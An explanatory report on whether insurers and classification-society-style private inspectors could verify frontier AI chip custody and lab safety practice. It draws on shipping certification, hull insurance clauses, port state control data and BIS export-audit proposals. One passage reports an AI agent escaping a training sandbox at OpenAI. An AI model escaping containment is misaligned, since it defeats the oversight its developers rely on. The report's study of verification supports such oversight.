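# Insurers and Classification Societies as Private Verifiers of Frontier AI Compute

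## What there is to verify in AI compute, and who verifies ships

Frontier AI compute is the stock of advanced chips, servers and data centres on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. Governments and companies make promises about this compute, for example that a buyer will keep chips in the country named on the licence, or that a laboratory will train no model above an agreed size. Rivals have little reason to rely on these promises unless someone can check them. Shipping has had private checkers for more than two centuries. Classification societies write technical rules for ships, inspect ships against them and issue certificates. Insurers give these certificates much of their force by refusing or limiting cover for ships without them. It is an open and increasingly pressing question whether comparable bodies could certify where AI chips are, who controls them and whether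 their operators follow safe practices.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

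Altman and Brockman want shared rules because caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. They wrote that when an AI agent got out of a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), OpenAI responded in September by pausing the training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". As Constantin pointed out, they did not specify a first limit, a penalty or who would check compliance. The lack of a checker matters because a company that loses ground by pausing will want to know that its competitors have paused too, and it can hardly take their word for it. OpenAI's leaders had already called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols in the company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also asked in 2026 for an international body that could slow frontier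 development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

Export licences raise the same difficulty in a more everyday form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of advanced chips. The worry is diversion, in which somebody moves the chips to a place, user or use that their owner did not declare or is not permitted. A licence does not help much if nobody knows what happened to the chips after export.

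A limit on capability is connected to a licence for hardware because the limit is hard to enforce without knowing about the hardware. A company could keep its declared model within the agreed perplexity score and train a stronger one on chips that nobody else knows it has. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked, in effect, how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and they started with where the chips are. They advise tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to find and advances in distributed training will let many sites train a model together.

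### Custody and safety practice

A verifier is any public or private body that checks a claim and reports whether it is true. It could certify two things about an AI company.

One thing to verify is custody, meaning who physically holds and controls the chips, and where, from manufacture to verified disposal. Inspectors need to establish how many chips there are, which ones they are, where they are, who controls them, and what happened to any reported broken. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to detect the removal of declared chips. Governments could start immediately if the owners let inspectors in. The high-tech version relies on attestation, in which a powered-on chip sends a cryptographic reply that proves which chip it is. Servers around the world can time these replies to work out roughly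 where the chip is. This avoids a site visit, but anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location, so the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Both versions require a trustworthy initial list of chips, because inspectors cannot notice that a chip is missing if they never knew it existed.

An operator could hide working chips from inspectors by reporting them as broken. Chips do fail, and operators legitimately scrap them or send them back. But if a company with 100,000 chips reports that 5 per cent of them have failed over some period, 5,000 chips come off the books and inspectors stop looking for them. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as their example of a modest cluster that could join others in a large training run.

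The other thing to certify is safety practice, or how a company behaves with the chips it has. This covers security against theft, model testing, monitoring of AI agents and incident response, and inspectors have to rely mostly on judgment to assess it. In the case of OpenAI's sandbox escape, an inspector with access to the company's records could probably establish that it paused training. But two competent, honest inspectors might disagree about whether it paused for long enough or repaired the right weakness.

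Testing has the same problem. Scher and Thiergart explain that for one country to accept an evaluation of another's model, the tested model must be the real one, the process must be secure for both sides, and the test must be effective. Engineers can use secure hardware to work on the first two conditions. On the third, they wrote in late 2024 that the science of evaluation was still in its early stages, and that verifiers might be unable to establish many important properties even if the hardware problems were solved. They thought an ideal agreement might make development depend on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They used the size of the training run instead, because the field's poor understanding of AI safety made such an agreement hard to discuss.

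Some checks require both counting and judgement. Under OpenAI's proposal, a verifier could measure a perplexity score but would have to judge whether the safeguards a company must show are adequate. Checking what the chips are doing also involves both. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and a verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running some of the declared jobs. They rate this kind of verification as difficult, partly because the re-running needs a computing site that both sides trust. Suppose 10,000 chips run through a 30-day month, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm the work for 7 million of them, someone must still judge whether a forbidden training run would fit into the other 200,000. Even custody can require judgement, because it isn't obvious who controls a chip that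 one company owns, a second houses and a third rents by the hour.

Accounting for chips is still worth distinguishing from monitoring the agents that run on them, because a company might do one well and fail at the other. The inspectors best suited to tracing missing chips, which takes patience and skill with serial numbers, may have nothing useful to offer on monitoring agents.

### The parties in ship safety

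*Classification societies* (2022), a guide from the International Association of Classification Societies, says the shipowner has overall responsibility for the safety and integrity of the ship, including how its crew operates and maintains it. Owners must also report any damage or deterioration that might affect the ship's certificate, and the guide accepts that classification works only if they cooperate openly and in good faith. The counterpart in AI is the owner of the chips, which is often not the laboratory that trains models on them, much as the merchant who charters a ship is often not its owner.

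A ship's flag state is the country where its owner registers it and whose law governs it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ships that fly its flag. IACS notes that many flag states lack the experts, staff or worldwide presence to do all the inspections themselves, so international conventions let them delegate the work to recognised organisations. These are classification societies that a government authorises to inspect and certify ships on its behalf. Delegation extends beyond small registries. The US National Academies list the US Coast Guard and its British and Canadian counterparts among the administrations that delegate, along with Panama and Liberia.

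The port state is the country whose port a foreign ship enters. Under port state control, its officers can board the ship, inspect it and detain it if they find serious faults. An owner chooses the ship's flag and classification society, but can avoid a country's port inspectors only by staying out of its ports. AI compute has no good equivalent, because a data centre does not travel between countries. Customs officers perhaps come closest, but they may see the chips only once, when they are imported.

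Under IACS's definition for its own members, a classification society publishes rules for the design, construction and survey (inspection by the society) of ships. It checks ships against those rules during construction and periodically afterwards, and publishes a register of the ships it classes. Nobody who builds, owns, equips, repairs or operates ships commercially may control it. A ship with a valid certificate is "in class", and one that falls short of the rules can lose its class. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but IACS members class over 90 per cent of the commercial tonnage in international trade, according to an estimate in IACS's *Classification societies* (2022).

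A classification society's certificate attests that a ship complies with the society's own rules. IACS warns readers not to take it as a warranty of safety or seaworthiness, because the society has no control over how the owner crews, runs and maintains the ship between surveys. The rules also generally leave out operational matters such as the number and qualifications of the crew. International conventions cover some of these matters, including accident prevention and pollution in normal running, and the same societies check compliance where a flag state has authorised them. But in classification itself, a surveyor mainly compares steel and machinery with written rules. That looks more like counting chips than judging how a laboratory handles its agents, though even the comparison with chips is imperfect, because a surveyor seldom has to establish whether the ship exists.

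The hull insurer pays the owner if the ship is damaged or lost. It has a financial stake in the ship's condition but no practical way to examine every ship itself, so hull policies commonly require the owner to keep the ship in class.

A protection and indemnity club, or P&I club, is a mutual insurer owned by its shipowner members. It covers their liability to others, such as the cost of cleaning up an oil spill or compensating an injured sailor. Members fund one another's claims, so careful owners have some reason to object to careless ones. Clubs can also take part in classification. At Lloyd's Register, the oldest classification society, only the Classification Committee may assign, suspend or withdraw class, and its members include shipowners, underwriters (the people who accept insured risks for a premium) and P&I club representatives. No other society has such outside members, according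 to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *History of Lloyd's Register's Classification Committee*.

### Lloyd's coffee house

Ship classification grew out of marine insurance. In the mid-eighteenth century, underwriters who did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London had to examine ships themselves or rely on second-hand reports. In 1760 the coffee house's customers formed a society to grade ships, and from 1764 it printed the grades in a register, in which "A1" came to denote the best. One purpose, according to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*, was to uncover deceptions by builders and owners about a ship's age, build and repairs. The society did not charge for surveys. It paid its surveyors, retired sea captains and the like, out of subscriptions to the register, as Lloyd’s Register Foundation's *The technical staff of Lloyd’s Register*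 records. The subscribers, most of them underwriters, relied on the grades.

Shipowners resented the arrangement. Underwriters held almost all of the 11 seats on the committee, which fined subscribers who showed the book to outsiders. In 1797 the committee ruled that a London-built ship could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. A rival register backed by shipowners appeared in 1799. According to the University of Oxford account, the competition made the grading less accurate, and both books lost their reputation for objectivity. By 1833 they had 238 subscribers between them. They merged the next year under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, and the combined register attracted 721 subscribers.

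### Three positions and four questions

Proposals for verifying AI compute differ on who should inspect it. Some people want governments to accredit private inspectors. Export auditors would check that nobody has diverted exported chips, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would assess AI developers against safety outcomes that the government sets. Others would rely on insurers, who would have money at stake if a company they covered caused harm. Still others want public officials, national or international, to do the inspections, because a private firm may not be willing to fail the client who pays it.

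Ships with valid certificates have sunk, and the remedy depends on whether the surveyors missed the defect, saw it and let it pass, or had no duty to look for it. Subscribers paid for inspections in the coffee-house days, but classification societies now live on fees, usually paid by the owner or builder of the ship under inspection. The National Academies state flatly that the societies have no conflict of interest with the parties they serve, but that claim needs testing.

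A system that depends on owners to report their own damage may work well for honest owners with worn-out ships, but it may work badly against fraud, because a smuggler won't report anything. A shipowner who dislikes one society's demands can also look for another society, or for a flag and an insurer with looser requirements, and a rich enough AI company may not need an insurer at all.

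## How classification and insurance control ships

An owner who leaves one classification society after a dispute usually needs a certificate from another, because insurers, banks, charterers and governments all ask for one. To see how they use it, suppose an owner orders a bulk carrier (a ship for loose cargo such as ore or grain) and asks one of the large societies to class it.

### From the plans to the certificate

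A classification society starts work before the ship is built, when its engineers check the plans against its rules. Surveyors then go to the shipyard to check that the builder follows the approved plans, and to the factories that make the steel, castings, engine and generators. They also attend the sea trials. If they find everything satisfactory, the society issues a certificate and the ship enters class.

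Because classification starts early, later surveyors can compare the ship with its approved plans and a record of how the yard built it. A chip inspector could use the initial list of chips in the same way.

If the ship enters class on 15 April 2026, its certificate expires on 15 April 2031. Under the five-year cycle that IACS describes, a surveyor must carry out an annual survey within three months either side of each anniversary, between 16 January and 15 July. This general look at the hull, machinery and equipment takes from a few hours to a few days. A more thorough intermediate survey takes place around the middle of the cycle, between January 2028 and July 2029.

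The special survey, which renews the certificate, can take several weeks. The ship usually has to come out of the water, and ultrasonic measurements show how much steel has corroded away. The owner can begin this survey at the fourth annual survey but must finish it by 15 April 2031, without the three months' grace that the annual survey allows. Surveyors also examine the ship's bottom twice in the five years, at most 36 months apart. Requirements get stricter as a ship ages. A young bulk carrier may stay afloat for the mid-cycle bottom examination, but from the age of fifteen it has to go into dry dock.

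Even so, surveyors don't inspect the whole ship. They may come aboard only once a year, and they mostly examine the ship by eye, checking only a sample of parts in detail. Guidelines identify where ships of a given age tend to corrode or crack. The certificate therefore records only that the ship complied with the rules at the time of the survey, as far as the surveyor could tell, and ships have sunk while holding a valid one.

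A surveyor's response to a fault depends on how serious it is. If damage threatens the strength or watertightness of the hull, the owner must repair it promptly and thoroughly. If a fault can wait, or a temporary repair will hold for a while, the society imposes a condition of class, which requires the owner to carry out a particular repair or survey by a set date to keep the ship in class. For a slight dent that does not affect the hull's strength, the surveyor may only make a note in the file. An AI verifier could also set conditions with deadlines. For example, it might give a data centre thirty days to replace a broken security camera, because withdrawing the certificate immediately would be excessive and a reminder might not be enough.

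### The day a ship loses class

Suppose the owner puts off the 2027 annual survey past 15 July. Under IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), class is suspended automatically unless a surveyor is already attending the ship to complete the survey. The ship is now "disclassed". The owner can regain class by completing the overdue survey, but not retroactively. If the engine room burns out on 1 August and the surveyor arrives on 10 August, the ship was out of class at the time of the fire. After six months of suspension, the society withdraws class altogether unless the ship has stopped trading, for instance because it is laid up.

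If a condition of class is overdue, the society starts a suspension procedure and decides whether to suspend class. It can postpone the deadline if the owner asks in time. It can also suspend class if an owner detects damage and doesn't request a survey, alters the ship without calling a surveyor, or loads it too deeply.

The society may extend the deadline for the special survey by up to three months if a dry dock or an essential spare part is unavailable. A surveyor must first attend the ship, do an annual survey, re-examine any conditions of class, complete as much of the special survey as practicable, and then recommend the extension. This seems a sensible way to handle requests for delay, because the owner can't get more time without an inspection.

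The society confirms the suspension in writing to the owner and the flag state, publishes it on its website and passes it to public databases. According to IACS, it informs underwriters only if they ask. The society may be slow to notice an overdue survey, because it records survey dates without systematically monitoring them. The other parties therefore need contracts that take effect even if nobody notices the problem at the time.

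### The gates

Hull policies show most clearly how insurance depends on classification. *Clause 4*, from Cefor, the association of Nordic marine insurers, compares the standard English hull terms of 1983 with their Nordic equivalent. Under the English terms, the insurance "shall terminate automatically" if the ship changes its classification society, or if its class expires or the society suspends or withdraws it, unless the underwriters agree otherwise in writing. If the ship is at sea, cover lasts until it reaches the next port.

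If the bulk carrier is two days from port on 16 July, it has two days of hull cover left, but if it is already in port, its cover ends immediately. The insurer doesn't have to show that the ship was unsafe or that the missed survey was connected to a later accident, because the policy had already ended when the accident happened.

The clause makes an exception when the society suspends class because of damage the policy covers, such as damage from hitting a rock. Without this exception, an accident could cancel the insurance against accidents. In these cases, cover ends only if the ship sails from its next port without the society's prior approval. The surveyor in effect decides whether the insured voyage can continue.

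Under the Nordic terms, too, cover ends when the ship loses class, unless the insurer explicitly agrees to continue it. If the ship is at sea at the time, cover lasts only until it reaches the nearest safe port in accordance with the insurer's instructions. The Nordic terms are more lenient when an owner only changes classification society. Cover continues, but the insurer may treat the change as an alteration of the risk and cancel with fourteen days' notice.

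London insurers later tightened the English wording in a revision of November 1995. *The New Institute Time Clauses Hulls*, a commentary in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, lists a greater emphasis on classification among the revision's three main changes. Under the newer wording, cover also ends when a periodic survey becomes overdue and the society has not agreed to an extension, so the insurer does not have to rely on the society to act. Both versions are still in use. The Swedish Club's *Mandatory Club Clauses for Hull and War* includes terms dated October 2026 for use with either.

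A protection and indemnity club usually makes class a condition of its cover too. The ship must be in class with a society the club accepts, and the owner must meet that society's requirements on time. Once the bulk carrier loses class, it may well remain entered with the club, but the owner can no longer count on the club to pay a claim. Clubs often keep some discretion to pay anyway, so losing class affects this cover less automatically than it affects the hull policy.

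Banks and charterers use the certificate in their own contracts. HandyBulk's *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)*, a trade guide, includes both among the parties whose decisions depend on class. A ship mortgage commonly requires the owner to keep the ship in class and insured, so a missed survey can breach both obligations. The bank may then be entitled to demand immediate repayment and, if necessary, have a court seize and sell the ship. The bank would probably prefer that the owner complete the survey, since a ship that cannot trade earns nothing to repay the loan. A contract to charter a ship for a period normally states its class. If the ship loses that class, the charterer may be able to stop paying hire, claim damages or end the contract, depending on the wording.

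Class also affects a ship's value. According to the legal textbook *Ship Sale and Purchase*, most buyers of second-hand ships rely on the society's records and on a certificate at delivery stating that the ship is in class and free of conditions. A condition of class can therefore cost an owner money well before its deadline if a buyer insists on the repair or a lower price.

Losing class doesn't by itself remove a ship from its flag state's registry, but the ship loses papers it needs to trade. For ships under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, the society must state in its letter to the flag state that the suspension implicitly invalidates certain statutory certificates, which governments require by law. The flag state then generally invalidates the certificates for construction and equipment. The owner could try another flag,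 but under the English hull terms that also ends the insurance unless the underwriters agree to the change.

The last check is at the port, where an officer who boards the bulk carrier and finds that its statutory certificates are no longer valid can detain it until the owner fixes the problem. An owner might persuade a friendly bank or charterer to overlook a missed survey, but would have to persuade the insurers, the flag state and the port as well. The weakness of this arrangement is that they all look at the same certificate, so if a surveyor wrongly passes a bad ship, most of them will accept it.

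### What insurers do themselves

In the days of Lloyd's coffee house, insurers could fairly be said to police shipping. Today, a hull insurer may cover a ship for years without sending anybody aboard. A classification society's surveyor finds defects such as a cracked frame, and the society decides what the owner must do about them. The insurer's contract makes it very expensive for the owner to ignore the society.

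Governments also help control ships. Under SOLAS, a ship must meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that its flag state recognises, or national standards that are equally safe. This rule would apply even to an owner who could afford to sail without insurance.

Insurers commission their own inspections, called condition surveys, when they need more information than the certificate provides. A P&I club typically orders one when an older ship applies to join, when a ship returns from a long lay-up, or when a member's ship has had a run of claims or been detained by a port. The insurer chooses the surveyor, who looks for whatever is likely to produce a claim. For a P&I club this might be leaking hatch covers that let seawater spoil the cargo, an unsafe gangway, or a crew that cannot lower the lifeboats. A ship can comply with its society's rules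 on steel and machinery and still do badly on several of these. If the results are poor, the club can demand repairs or restrict cover.

Some P&I clubs also examine how the shipping company is managed ashore. Rule 34 of the Shipowners' Club's *Club Rules 2026* (2026) covers management audits as well as surveys of vessels. Judging an AI laboratory's safety practice would perhaps require something closer to a condition survey and management audit than to a class survey. But an insurer orders these selectively, for its own purposes, and has no general duty to publish the findings.

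### The same surveyor, working for a government

When a society acts as a recognised organisation, its surveyor also checks fire protection, lifesaving equipment and pollution control, along with parts of the hull and machinery that class rules already cover. According to IACS, the society can in most cases demand repairs and withdraw the statutory certificate if the owner doesn't make them. It answers to the flag state for this work. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, requires it to demonstrate technical competence and have independent auditors certify its quality system.

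The flag state decides how much to delegate, and written agreements set out the society's authority. About 100 governments that are parties to SOLAS have found that IACS members meet the requirements. To save time, societies try to carry out statutory and class surveys together, and many flag states have put most statutory surveys on the same five-year cycle. Where class rules and a convention overlap, a flag state can accept the class survey as its own. This is efficient, but the government's certificate and the private one may then both rest on one person's view of the same steel, which is much weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

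Members of IACS generally do statutory work only on ships they class. The main exceptions are ship security and the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, under which an inspector assesses how a company manages safety. An owner whose ships are classed by several societies may prefer to have one of them certify a common safety management system for the whole fleet. ISM certification is the part of the shipping regime closest to certifying behaviour, and it is part of public law rather than classification itself.

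### Port state control

Port inspectors are a check on the owner, the flag state and the classification society, because none of the three chooses them. Governments in a region usually coordinate their inspections. For example, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) includes the maritime authorities of Canada and most of coastal Europe. Its officers inspect ships according to risk and publish the result for every ship.

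Port state control officers in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They found at least one fault in 9,879 inspections (about 60 per cent), detained ships 688 times (4.18 per cent) and banned ships from their ports 19 times. Over three years, most bans followed repeated detentions, and nearly all the others were for ships that had permission to sail to a repair yard but didn't go there. Officers pick out risky ships, so the detention rate is not an estimate for the world fleet. But the results do show that a second inspector can still find many faults on ships with valid papers. The most common single type of fault concerned safety management under the ISM Code, with 2,322 cases, followed by defective fire doors and similar openings.

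The inspection results also let port states grade flag states and recognised organisations. Norwegian ships had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections between 2023 and 2025, while ships under the flag of Cameroon had 44 in 138. Paris MoU counts a detention against a recognised organisation only if it holds the organisation responsible for the fault. These counts add up to 101 for 2025, and some may refer to the same ship, so the organisations were responsible for at most about one detention in seven. Most of the rest were due to how owners and crews looked after the ship.

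The grading method allows for luck. Paris MoU takes a detention rate of 2 per cent as its yardstick and works out how far a count could stray from it by chance. For $N$ inspections and a yardstick $p$, the limits are

$$Np \pm \left(0.5 + 1.645\sqrt{Np(1-p)}\right)$$

A society with fewer detentions than the lower limit is graded "high", and one with more than the upper limit is graded "low" or worse. The Croatian Register of Shipping had 220 inspections over the three years, so its yardstick was 4.4 detentions and its limits were about 0 and 8. Its one detention fell between them, so it was graded "medium". The Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai had a slightly worse rate, with 42 detentions in 8,908 inspections, but was graded "high" because its lower limit was 156. A medium grade for a small society may only mean that officers have seen too few of its ships to be sure how well it performs.

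Eleven organisations earned a high grade, eighteen a medium and three a low. The low grades went to the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping and a catch-all group of small organisations, whose ships had 35 detentions in 342 inspections. DNV, a large Norwegian society, had 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. Chance can't explain the gap in samples of this size, but the organisations class different kinds of ship, and those with low grades may start with worse ones.

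An overall grade can stay good despite a bad year. Paris MoU reported a "measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" in 2025, although the decline had not yet affected the grades. It also warns that substandard ships now pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, which puts them outside its ordinary inspections. It is also worried about false flags and fraudulent certificates.

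This is useful for AI because someone outside the classification system collects data on how well each private inspector performs. A government that accredited private chip auditors could do much the same by sending its own inspectors to a sample of the data centres each auditor had passed. It would need a legal right to enter them, just as a port state gains the right to board a ship when it comes into port.

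### IACS and its common rules

Seven leading societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968. IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) lists twelve members: the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), Bureau Veritas, China Classification Society, Croatian Register of Shipping, DNV, Indian Register of Shipping, Korean Register, Lloyd's Register, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, Polish Register of Shipping, RINA and Türk Loydu. The Russian register left in 2022, and Turkey's Türk Loydu has joined since. Maritime Professional still counted twelve members in January 2026. ABS reports in its *Annual Review 2025* that it became the largest at the end of 2025, with 312 million gross tons, a measure of ships' internal volume.

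According to figures in IACS's review, its members class 1.39 billion of the world's 1.48 billion gross tons, or about 94 per cent, which supports the usual claim of over 90 per cent. By number, however, they class 57,283 of 73,148 ships, or 78 per cent. The almost 16,000 ships they don't class are on average about a quarter the size of those they do. Somebody designing a system for AI would want to know which percentage its coverage was likely to resemble, because a few thousand chips in a small, uncertified data centre could matter more than a small coaster does at sea.

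IACS sets minimum technical requirements, which its members write into their own rules. A member may set stricter rules, or may declare a reservation with technical reasons. However, for the hulls of bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers, IACS has adopted Common Structural Rules that allow no reservations. The owner of a bulk carrier therefore cannot get a weaker hull approved by taking the plans from one member to another. If the owner later changes society, a procedure in IACS (2022) allows the new society to accept the ship only after the owner has cleared any overdue surveys and conditions of class.

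Each member society must also undergo a yearly audit against an international quality standard and IACS's own scheme, carried out by an accredited certification body independent of IACS and its members, according to IACS. In 2024 IACS and its members helped turn a separate body that assesses the quality of recognised organisations into a legal entity, and their involvement is a reason not to rely too heavily on its assessments. The port inspection figures are harder to dispute, and they may soon matter more. The Paris MoU countries plan to change how they grade flag states and recognised organisations in July 2027, and IACS has begun to consider how new port state scoring might affect its own membership rules, according to the trade site NAFSGreen.

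## The case for accredited private inspectors of AI hardware and AI developers

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal by Onni Aarne and Grunewald for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls for BIS to accredit private, for-profit companies as export auditors. These auditors would check that buyers abroad still have the AI chips they bought. One firm that could do this work is Bureau Veritas, which is one of the twelve members of IACS but earns most of its money from inspecting things other than ships.

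Proponents of private inspection first point out that the government has few inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year to confirm what happened to exported items, and these have to cover millions of controlled items of every kind. Aarne and Grunewald think BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips. According to Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of another federal agency, the Commerce Department's inspector general also found recently that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its checks in China and Hong Kong.

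Aarne and Grunewald cite an estimate that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, cites a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which put the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Even the low end of the range is far more than BIS could trace with 1,500 checks.

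### How export auditing would work

Importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited auditor. The auditor would submit an audit plan to BIS for approval, carry out the inspections and report any evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to follow its plan. BIS would be in a similar position to a flag state that delegates surveys to a recognised organisation.

BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or it could create a licence exception that lets a sale go ahead without the usual licence if the buyer hires an auditor. Industry would probably accept the exception more readily, because companies would avoid the need for a licence in return for accepting inspectors.

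An auditor of AI chips would mainly check who is using them and whether anyone has moved them to a forbidden place. Aarne and Grunewald's "basic gold standard" is a random visit to a data centre, in which the inspector checks that the number of servers is right and examines a few chosen at random. Auditors could also develop cheaper methods, which BIS would have to approve. Besides Bureau Veritas, the candidates include the inspection companies SGS and TÜV, the Big Four accounting firms, manufacturers and new specialist companies. Any firm that met BIS's standards could compete for clients, so BIS wouldn't have to choose among them.

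Classification societies have less of this freedom over methods because IACS sets common requirements, which leave shipowners less room to shop for a lenient society. Each export auditor would have its own plan, and importers would presumably prefer the least troublesome one. BIS would have to hold every plan to the same standard, or competition would reward leniency as well as efficiency.

Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to fourteen staff could run it. BIS already does similar work through its Validated End-User programme. It vets foreign companies, receives their reports, arranges site visits and can revoke their authorisation.

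### What the inspections would cost

Grunewald and Aarne estimate that, if auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price.

These figures imply that each inspection costs about $3,000, since seventy a month is 840 a year. If $2.5 million is 0.005 per cent of the purchase value, a million chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each. The audits would add $2.50 per chip per year.

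Three thousand dollars seems low for a visit that may involve international flights, a day or two at the site and a written report. But even if each inspection cost ten times as much, the annual total would be $25 million, only 0.05 per cent of the value of the chips.

The number of sites matters much more. To see why, suppose that the chips are spread over sites of equal size, that auditors turn up at random, and that a visit always reveals missing chips. If each site gets an average of $\lambda$ visits a month, the chance of at least one visit in the six months after a diversion is $1-e^{-6\lambda}$. For a 95 per cent chance,

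$$1-e^{-6\lambda}=0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{6}\approx 0.5$$

So each site needs a visit about every two months. Seventy inspections a month would cover 140 sites, with about 7,100 chips at each. The table shows how the total cost, at about $3,000 an inspection, changes if the same million chips are spread over fewer or more sites.

| Chips per site | Sites | Inspections per month | Cost per year | Share of purchase value |
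|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 | 10 | $0.36 million | 0.0007% |
| 7,100 | 140 | 70 | $2.5 million | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | $18 million | 0.04% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | $180 million | 0.36% |

Buyers who have spent $50 billion on chips could afford even the inspections in the last row. But that row requires 60,000 inspections a year, forty times as many as BIS now makes for all goods, and somebody would have to find and train the inspectors.

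Averaging over chips is also a problem because a smuggler doesn't pick chips at random. Suppose 950,000 of the million chips are in 19 sites of 50,000 each, and the other 50,000 are in 500 small sites of 100 each. An auditor could visit the 19 large sites every six months, never enter a small one, and still meet the target of 95 per cent for a random chip. A smuggler who understood this would set up a small site. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes a related criticism of export compliance audits in general. If a few bad actors are responsible for much of the diversion, easy, scripted audits applied uniformly to every distributor will have no appreciable effect on it.

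BIS could fix this by requiring a 95 per cent chance of detection at every site. The 519 sites in the example would then need about 260 inspections a month, which would cost about $9 million a year, or 0.02 per cent of the chips' value. Audits would still be cheap, although 70 inspections may be too few. BIS could also require more visits to buyers with short histories or unclear owners.

It is less safe to assume that an inspector can tell a working server from a dummy, or that detection within six months is soon enough. By then the chips may be in another country, and the auditor can only report them missing. The risk of such a report should deter a cloud company that hopes to buy more chips next year, but it may not deter a front company that wanted only one shipment.

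Avellar (2026), a colleague at the same institute, is less enthusiastic about site visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes them as effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The two views can be reconciled, since a visit can be cheap compared with a hall full of chips and still take up a day of a scarce inspector's time. Avellar suggests using the timing of chips' replies as a first line of detection, with anomalies triggering a video or on-site inspection. This would help most with small, scattered sites, where visits cost the most per chip. It would help less while chips are in transit or in a warehouse and have not yet been switched on.

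As Avellar noted in July 2026, no system for accrediting third-party auditors exists yet.

### Private checks already in use

BIS already relies on private inspectors in a few places. One is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, whose Shaheen III system includes the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. The university runs the system under a US export licence, and Alvarez & Marsal, a third-party security consultant approved by the Commerce Department, oversees compliance with the licence's conditions. The firm's white paper is also the main source on how well the arrangement works. The firm discloses this interest and asks readers to take it into account. This interest matters because the paper recommends making such consultants a permanent part of the export system.

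The white paper describes a much broader service than counting chips. The service covers who can use a system, including remotely, what work they may do on it, and whether they could take a trained model away. It also includes an inventory of hardware by serial number, from purchase to disposal. KAUST adapted a committee that had reviewed research computing since 2009 so that it could also screen users and uses for the export licence. Alvarez & Marsal reports that the project met the deadlines of the manufacturer, BIS and the university.

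These arrangements are expensive. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a large AI programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to reach verified production at scale, and would spend a single-digit percentage of its total cost of ownership on them. Even 1 per cent of the $50 billion in Aarne and Grunewald's example is $500 million, or $100 million a year over five years, which is forty times the cost of their audits. The worst shortage is of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud computing. The firm also concedes that its two showcase projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

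The other showcase is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 announced plans to build an "assurance framework" that would continuously show where its advanced US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The chips would operate inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments, with staff screening, access controls and constant logging. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track how its clusters use their compute. Alvarez & Marsal, some of whose staff helped design this environment at a previous firm, writes about the framework as though it were already working. But G42 would be operating the controls on its own chips, so an outsider would still have to check the records. Good internal controls make those records much more useful to an inspector, just as a well-kept maintenance log helps a ship surveyor.

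The most formal use of private inspectors is in a BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an independent laboratory must test the chips before every shipment and confirm in writing that their performance is within the limits. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the tests there, and it must have no Chinese ownership and no financial tie to the exporter or the user.

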